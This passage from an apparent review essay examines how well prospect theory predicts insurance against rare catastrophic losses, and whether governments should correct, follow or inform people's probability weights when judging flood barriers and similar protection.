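| Expectation-based loss aversion | 0.05 | 32% |

None of the seventeen models beat random guesses more than half the time. This comparison penalizes models that often predict full cover or none, because a random number is usually closer to an intermediate choice. The correlations do not have that problem, and for prospect theory they are close to zero.

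The models failed partly because people responded weakly to price. When the price rose from the expected loss to twice that amount, cover fell by about 9 percentage points, whereas an expected utility model measured with losses predicted a fall of 56 points. People also bought more cover as the loss became more likely, while the models with probability weighting predicted they would buy less.

The parameters were slightly better at predicting which people would buy more insurance in a given decision. People with stronger probability weighting bought more cover against unlikely losses, as the theory implies. But even when the best model predicted that one person would buy 10 percentage points more cover than another, the actual difference averaged only 0.8 points.

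Noisy measurement probably weakened these results, since the parameters came from a few switching points in the tables. Yet the people who responded most consistently to price were not much more predictable. Jaspersen and colleagues also estimated parameters from the insurance decisions themselves, using 481 people's choices at two prices to predict their purchases at a much higher price. The model now beat random guesses 64% of the time, compared with 76% for assuming that each person would buy their usual amount.

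If individual parameters cannot predict choices of similar size made in the same half-hour, there is little reason to trust them for a catastrophe. Losing a house is very different from a $3 loss with at least a 5% chance. However, people may think harder about a house, and the flood data suggest that the 1992 parameters have some predictive value among buyers.

### Protection that might fail

People seem to intensely dislike the possibility that an insurer won't pay. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 yearly chance of burning down. The median student would pay $700 for full insurance. For a policy with a 1% chance of not paying a claim, the median fell 28% to $500, which is less than the expected payout. In another survey, 75 money managers wanted a 25% discount on insurance for a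 foreign investment if the insurer had the same chance of not paying.

Expected utility cannot explain discounts this large. With logarithmic utility, a student who would pay $700 for the reliable policy should pay about $693 for the less reliable one. Wakker and colleagues tried twenty utility functions, some with extreme risk aversion, and the largest discount any of them predicted was 1.4%.

Their explanation is that people overweight the chance of both having a fire and not being paid, which is 1 in 20,000. If the value function is nearly straight, the proportional cut in price is about

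w(0.00005) / w(0.005)

With one of Prelec's curves, this ratio is 0.23, close to the discounts people wanted.

Jaspersen and colleagues argue in a theoretical paper that this explains the price of full cover but not how much cover people would choose. Overweighting increases the weight on both unpaid claims and losses that the insurer pays. With the preferences from the Munich experiment and a 1% chance of loss, probability weighting predicts that people want more cover than expected utility predicts, unless about 95% of claims go unpaid. American property insurers ran into financial trouble at a rate of only 0.8% a year between 1969 and 2002. At realistic default rates, weighting therefore predicts more insurance than expected utility does, but people buy less than expected utility predicts.

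The two results are compatible, because a large discount on a very high price can still leave a high price. Neither weighting curve explains both the students' discount and the price they would pay for reliable insurance. With a straight value function, the Prelec curve that explains the discount implies a price of about $6,500, nine times the median answer. Tversky and Kahneman's formula with the meta-analytic averages implies about $740, which is close to the median, but a discount of only 6%.

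The surveys were hypothetical, and the unreliable policy was strange. After a fire, the company would draw a two-digit number and refuse to pay if it matched the last two digits of the customer's social security number. Some students may have wanted a discount for dealing with such a company. But in a survey of 57 business students, the median price for a policy that always paid 99% of the damage was 95% of the price of full insurance, compared with 50% for the policy with a 1% chance of paying nothing.

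Wakker and colleagues note that most precautions resemble unreliable insurance, because they lower a risk without removing it. With the 1992 parameters, the household with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 would pay 439 to remove the risk but only about 145 to halve it. This difference could explain why people undervalue flood barriers compared with complete protection. It does not explain why they take no precautions, since the household would still pay almost three times the expected saving of 50.

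### A direct measure of catastrophic risk perception

Manghi and Di Cagno combined the parameters of each of their 91 participants into an index of how seriously that person takes a catastrophe. Leaving out the minus sign, the index is the average of

w⁻(0.05) × λx^β

over the losses x in the experiment. The mean weight was 0.16, over three times the probability, and the mean λ was 1.99.

These numbers come from hypothetical choices about a risk that is not remote. The estimate of λ comes from one gamble per person, with a 5% chance of a gain and a 95% chance of a loss, almost the reverse of a rare disaster. λ also raises the index, even though it cancels out of the price of protection when people count the premium as a loss.

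Manghi and Di Cagno checked the index against people's ratings of four real dangers, on a scale from 1 to 10. They report correlations of 0.72 to 0.79, which would be remarkably high. Their own regressions contradict this. In a regression with one predictor and n people, the correlation is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the coefficient divided by its standard error. For fatal disease, the coefficient is 0.574 and the standard error 0.208, so t is 2.76 and r is 0.28. The correlations for nuclear war and a serious accident are also just under 0.3, and the one for a pandemic is 0.15. If the regressions are right, the index explains between 2% and 8% of the variation in people's ratings.

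In the real-money part of the experiment, people offered an average of €2.21 to remove their own 5% risk of losing €20, and €1.92 when everyone in the room shared the risk. They paid a randomly drawn price if it was below their offer. The €2.21 average is close to the €2.20 implied by the median weight of 0.11, but below the €3.20 implied by the mean weight of 0.16.

The 13% drop in offers for a shared risk is better evidence than the index, because the same people faced the same chance and loss in both conditions. Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that sharing a risk makes people less loss averse. But neither people's measured λ nor their experience of past disasters predicted how much their offers fell. In a survey question, participants also said they would pay less to remove the risk of nuclear war than the risk of a fatal illness, but this is weak evidence about sharing because the two dangers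 differ in much more than the number of people they affect.

### Other reasons for going uninsured

People may refuse disaster insurance because they expect the government to compensate them, doubt that the insurer will pay, or underestimate the danger. These beliefs are separate from how people value or weight a loss. The table shows how strong each belief would have to be, on its own, for the household to refuse cover at the fair premium of 100. Without any of these beliefs, the household would pay at most 439 under the first set of parameters and 129 under the second, which uses the linear in log odds curve. The calculation for public aid assumes that insured households receive none.

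| Belief | 1992 estimates | Meta-analytic averages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss that public aid will cover | 77% | 22% |
| Chance that the insurer will not pay | 63% | 7% |
| Chance of the flood (true chance 1 in 1,000) | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 1,300 |

With the 1992 estimates, only extreme beliefs would stop the household from insuring, but with the meta-analytic averages, a little optimism or distrust is enough. Insurers usually charge more than the fair premium, so in practice weaker beliefs would be enough to stop it.

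Misjudged probability has the best experimental support as an explanation for underinsurance of rare losses. Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin cite a 2017 study by Krawczyk and colleagues in which people kept underestimating unlikely, large losses even as they learned about the risk. They also cite experiments, including the one by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, that stated the exact probability and found no underinsurance. But these experiments also removed the hope of public aid and most reasons for distrust, so they cannot show that misjudged probability is the main cause outside the laboratory.

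Manghi and Di Cagno cite research on flood preparedness in which people took less action because they assumed that the government or their neighbours would step in. Their experiment suggests that some of this reluctance has another cause, since people paid 13% less to remove a shared risk even when nobody could rescue them. That difference is too small to explain why most people buy nothing, though it could matter for those who are almost indifferent about buying.

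Distrust of insurers is also a plausible explanation. People react strongly to a 1% risk that the insurer will default, and Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin cite field evidence that doubts about payment reduce demand. However, distrust cannot easily explain why someone would buy a warranty for a washing machine but no flood insurance for a house, unless they trust the warranty seller more than the flood insurer.

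A tight budget can explain that choice more easily, because the warranty costs much less than the flood policy. Poor households may also be unable to afford insurance that they value. *A behavioral decomposition of willingness to pay for health insurance* (Baillon, Kraft and colleagues, 2022) starts from the low enrolment in health insurance among low-income populations, despite the risk of large medical bills. But lack of money is a poor explanation when homeowners pay extra for a low deductible and go without flood cover, since they could raise the deductible and spend the saving on flood cover.

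To separate these explanations, researchers could ask insured and uninsured homeowners how likely they think a flood is, how much aid they expect and whether they trust insurers, and then offer them cover at randomly chosen prices. If people who knew the true probability, expected no aid, trusted the insurer and could afford cheap cover still refused it, their refusal would be much stronger evidence about how they value and weight the loss.

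## Whether public decisions should use people's weights

A government deciding whether to build a flood barrier can ask residents what the protection is worth to them. If residents overweight or ignore the risk, their answers will reflect that. Prospect theory describes how people choose, so it predicts these answers, but it gives officials no reason to follow them. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether officials should correct the answers, rely on the probabilities instead, accept citizens' attitudes to risk, or explain the risk better before asking.

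### Correcting stated values

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, treat expected utility as the right rule for making decisions but the wrong way to interpret people's answers to questions about gambles. Decision analysts often measure utilities by asking people to compare a sure outcome with a gamble. Some ask for the probability that makes the two equally good, and others fix the probability and ask for the sure outcome. Under expected utility both methods should give the same utilities, but in practice they do not. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker use prospect theory to remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion from the answers, and then apply expected utility with the corrected utilities. In their experiment, this eliminated the discrepancy. They recommend the correction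 when the analyst cannot resolve the inconsistencies by talking with the people who gave the answers.

Suppose a patient would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to cure a chronic illness. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected utility gives life with the illness a utility of 0.999. The correction treats the illness as the reference point, so that a cure is a gain and death is a loss. If p is the chance of a cure, the corrected utility is

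U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)]

With the 1992 parameters, U is 0.981, which makes the illness 19 times as bad, relative to death, as the uncorrected answer implies. If λ is 1.31 instead of 2.25, the multiple is 11.

An analyst can apply the same idea to willingness to pay. Suppose a household would pay 439 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its home and everything in it, a loss with no market price. If the household counts the payment as a loss, λ cancels out, and the corrected amount is

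439 × [p / w⁻(p)]^(1/β)

This keeps the household's diminishing sensitivity to losses. An analyst who also considers diminishing sensitivity a bias would instead calculate the sure loss that is as bad as losing the home, 439 / w⁻(p)^(1/β), and multiply it by the probability p. The table shows both results.

| Parameters assumed | Keeping diminishing sensitivity | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 estimates | 39 | 100 |
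| Meta-analytic averages, linear in log odds | 20 | 341 |
| Meta-analytic averages, one-parameter Prelec | 5 | 83 |

A barrier that costs 90 per household would easily pass a cost-benefit test that used the stated 439. After correction, it passes in only two of the six cases. The policy decision therefore depends on the choice of parameters, which nobody has measured for losses like this one. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout object more generally that the theory needs to explain laboratory data much better before anyone takes it seriously.

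The correction does help reconcile answers to different survey questions. With the 1992 parameters, a household that would pay 439 to remove the risk would demand 1,130 to accept it, and the correction turns both answers into 39. But if the analyst assumes a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.31 when the household's is 2.25, the 1,130 becomes 72 instead of 39.

The correction doesn't work for people who ignore the danger, because they offer nothing for the barrier and the formula leaves their offer at zero. If some people in a town offer too much and others ignore the risk, the correction lowers the high offers without raising the low ones, so the average could end up well below what the barrier is worth.

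Asking people to compare two gambles might make the correction unnecessary. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) had 65 economics students in Spain value states of health in five ways. Prospect theory was more consistent than expected utility when students compared a sure outcome with a gamble, but expected utility worked just as well when they compared two gambles. However, the researchers based the comparisons of two gambles on a 35% chance, which people distort very little, so the result may not apply to remote disasters. They also had to guess the reference point for each question, because prospect theory does not specify it.

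### Relying on the probabilities

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people who are afraid of an outcome focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. He concludes that officials should base decisions on the probability of harm, even when the public demands otherwise. Sunstein and Zeckhauser note in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that this neglect goes beyond overweighting, because people's response to probability then depends on the kind of danger.

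Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the average offer was $71 for a risk of 1 in a million and $194 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. With a gruesome description, the averages were $133 and $241. Under expected utility, the offers for the larger risk should be roughly ten times as high. The experiment is good evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, but poor evidence that emotion is the reason, because the description had no statistically significant effect on that response.

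Sunstein also cites *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001), which found that people would pay about the same average premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. This response to probability is flatter than the usual weighting curves predict, as was the response to vague probabilities in the experiment by Schade and colleagues.

If officials follow the public, they may spend heavily on frightening but very unlikely dangers and neglect less dramatic ones. In the summer of 2001, vivid reports of shark attacks led to new regulations, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. Neglecting a small risk can do just as much harm. One person may sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people who face it should expect 400 deaths. Sunstein therefore wants agencies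 to weigh costs against benefits, and he thinks the courts offer some protection. In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court required the federal workplace safety agency to show a significant risk before regulating toxic substances.

One reply is that fear is itself a harm, however unlikely the danger. Sunstein accepts this. If reassurance fails, and people are miserable or take wasteful precautions of their own, a government may be justified in acting to reduce their fear. A barrier that costs 250 per household and prevents an expected loss of 100 is worth building if it also gives each household relief worth at least 150.

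Relief is hard to count, though, because the amount people say they would pay for the barrier probably already includes it. Adding it separately would count it twice. The barrier might also bring little relief. Studies that Sunstein cites found that discussing a remote danger increased people's concern, even when the discussion was mostly reassuring. A long public debate about the barrier could have the same effect.

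Citizens may also have good reason to doubt the official probability. Before the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, companies in the industry considered such an accident too unlikely to worry about, according to Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*. Suppose officials put the chance of an accident at 1 in a million, but a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that they are badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The resident's own estimate is then

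0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

That is 11 times the official figure, mostly because of the doubt. If officials lowered their estimate to 1 in 10 million, the resident's estimate would fall by only about 8%. It can therefore be quite reasonable to react about the same way to different official probabilities, which weakens the case for calling this neglect.

Distrust is a less convincing explanation for Rottenstreich and Hsee's electric shock experiment, in which people offered to pay not much more to avoid a 99% chance of a shock than to avoid a 1% chance. People would have to disbelieve the experimenter almost completely for distrust to make their two answers so similar.

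Sunstein makes an exception when nobody can assign a probability to the outcomes. It may then be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But this rule gives little guidance when every option could end badly. For instance, genetically engineered crops might damage the environment, but restricting them might mean losing environmental and health benefits.

### Accepting attitudes to risk

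The philosopher Lara Buchak defends some of the caution that the correction would remove. Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, summarized in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017), proposes *risk-weighted expected utility* as a theory of how rational people may choose. If an act has outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, its value is

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ)[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

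summed from i = 2 to n. Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, and the risk function r determines how much an improvement counts when it comes only some of the time. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

A household that faces a single large loss with probability p gives that loss a weight of 1 − r(1 − p). With r(x) = x², one of Buchak's examples, a 1 in 1,000 chance has a weight of almost 0.002, twice the probability. If utility is proportional to money, the household may rationally pay up to 200 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000. A power function would need an exponent of about 8.4 to match the 1992 weight of 0.0084, but a benefit with a 50% chance would then count for only 0.3% of its utility. Someone who is that cautious about floods but reasonable about even chances needs an r with a more complicated shape, which the theory allows.

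Buchak argues that two people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, yet disagree about how much the worst 1% of cases should count against the rest. Neither has to be mistaken, because each can pursue their own aims consistently. The main example is Maurice Allais's paradox. Many people prefer an acceptable prize for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of the same prize, a 10% chance of a better one and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of the better prize to an 11% chance of the acceptable one. No set of utilities makes both choices fit expected utility, but many people consider them reasonable.

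The theory can make choices inconsistent over time, an objection that Briggs (2015) discusses in a review of *Risk and Rationality*. Suppose a town can operate its floodgates in a standard or an experimental way. There is an 89% chance that no flood will come, in which case both methods have a utility of 80. In a flood, the standard method still gives 80, while the experimental one gives either 100 (a 10% chance overall) or 0 (a 1% chance). With r(p) = p², the experimental method is worth

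0.99² × 80 + 0.1² × 20 ≈ 78.6

The town therefore chooses the standard method. But if it learned from a forecast that a flood was coming, it would switch to the experimental method, which would then have a 10 in 11 chance of success and be worth (10/11)² × 100, or about 82.6.

Because the town can foresee this, it would give up as much as 1.4 units of utility today to avoid hearing the forecast. If it gives up one unit and keeps the standard method, it ends up with 79, when it could have had 80 by giving up nothing and keeping the standard method anyway.

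Buchak replies that the better sequence is not available to a town that knows it would switch. Alternatively, the town can make a plan and stick to it, which protects it from this kind of loss. Neither answer suits a public agency very well, because the agency would have to pay not to know about floods, or refuse to act on a forecast even when acting seemed best.

Another difficulty is that the value of protection depends on which risks the government groups together. Suppose 100,000 households each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000. With r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, each household would pay 200 for protection. If the government applies the same r to the national total, it should pay only about 106 per household, because the number of homes lost will usually be close to 100. If the 1 in 1,000 risk is instead a single flood that would destroy every home,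 the government should again pay 200 per household. Grouping therefore reduces the extra caution least when a catastrophe would hit everyone at once.

Buchak accepts this dependence because r measures a person's attitude to their whole situation rather than to each bet. Briggs considers it a drawback of the theory because it makes one gamble hard to value independently of the others. A government would also have to decide whether the relevant situation is the household's or the nation's.

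In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. One way is to redescribe the outcomes, so that escaping a flood after running a serious risk counts as worse than never having been in danger. Officials could then respect people's caution by including it in the outcomes, without adjusting the probabilities. Buchak devotes part of her book to rejecting this strategy. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the deeper objection that people who depart from expected utility have preferences that do not match their own estimates of what each act is worth.

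Even if Buchak is right, the defence does not cover loss aversion. The formula ranks complete outcomes, which include everything the person cares about, and has no reference point that divides them into gains and losses. If losing a family home causes grief, that grief is part of the outcome's utility. But if people prefer one programme when outcomes are described as deaths and another when the same outcomes are described as survivors, no risk function can explain the change. Because the formula has no reference point, Buchak's argument also does not support separate weighting curves for gains and losses.

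It also does not support ignoring small probabilities completely. If r always rises with p, as in Briggs's account, a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin must have some weight, so a person should be willing to pay something to remove it.

Buchak's theory also does not require governments to be cautious. Ahmed's review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak accepts that people who follow expected utility are rational and denies only that everyone must follow it. Citizens can therefore disagree about how cautious to be without anyone being irrational. Each household can act on its own attitude when buying private insurance, but neighbours behind one flood barrier all get the same protection. Jackson and Kunreuther, in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, identify this disagreement as a basic problem in regulating nuclear power.

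### Making small probabilities meaningful

Before deciding whether to follow people's weights, officials could try to make the probabilities easier to understand. Camerer and Kunreuther (1989), in *Decision processes for low probability events*, survey how people misjudge unlikely dangers and consider information, economic incentives, compensation and regulation as remedies. They recommend surveys and experiments to learn how people make decisions about such dangers, so that governments can design policy accordingly.

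In experiments, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and compared it with other risks, such as death in a car crash, to see whether people could then judge which plants were safer. Kunreuther and colleagues conclude that people need fairly rich context to tell small probabilities apart, particularly comparison scenarios placed along the probability scale, so that they can draw on their own feelings about those risks.

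A single probability gives most people no sense of whether a risk is high or low. This explains the flat premiums without assuming strong emotion or an unusual weighting curve, because people who saw only one probability had nothing to compare it with. A leaflet about a plant with a 1 in a million annual risk could give readers a comparison by describing one familiar danger that is ten times more likely and another that is ten times less likely.

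Showing people how a risk compares with normal levels may not be enough to offset their outrage about it. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste with reactions to radon, a natural gas that causes much less anger. Sunstein reports that the difference in outrage affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold difference after Sandman and colleagues showed people how the risks compared with normal levels.

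Sandman and colleagues found that comparisons could considerably reduce the sense of threat when they came from a trusted, neutral source. Conflicting estimates can increase it. In an experiment by Kip Viscusi, people who received one high and one low estimate of a danger gave more weight to the high one, whether it came from government or industry. An agency that publishes a wide range of honest estimates may therefore cause more alarm than it intends.

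In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests reminding people of real disasters when they ignore a danger. A vivid example can prompt precautions when a statistic does not. One objection is that this exploits the same insensitivity to probability that Sunstein criticizes. He answers that a democratic government may use such images against serious risks because voters can punish it for abuse. But he says no strategy has proved effective at calming people who already fear a remote danger. The effects of a campaign that frightens people too much would therefore be hard to reverse.

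Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues define a good decision as one that people would consider appropriate after careful training in decision analysis. They doubt that governments are less biased than their citizens. They recommend stating risks over longer periods, but doubt that information alone will be enough, and also suggest financial incentives. A homeowner who won't spend $10,000 on storm shutters might buy them if offered a long-term loan and an insurance discount. If the discount exceeds the loan payments, the homeowner saves money every year, regardless of how much they think about hurricanes.
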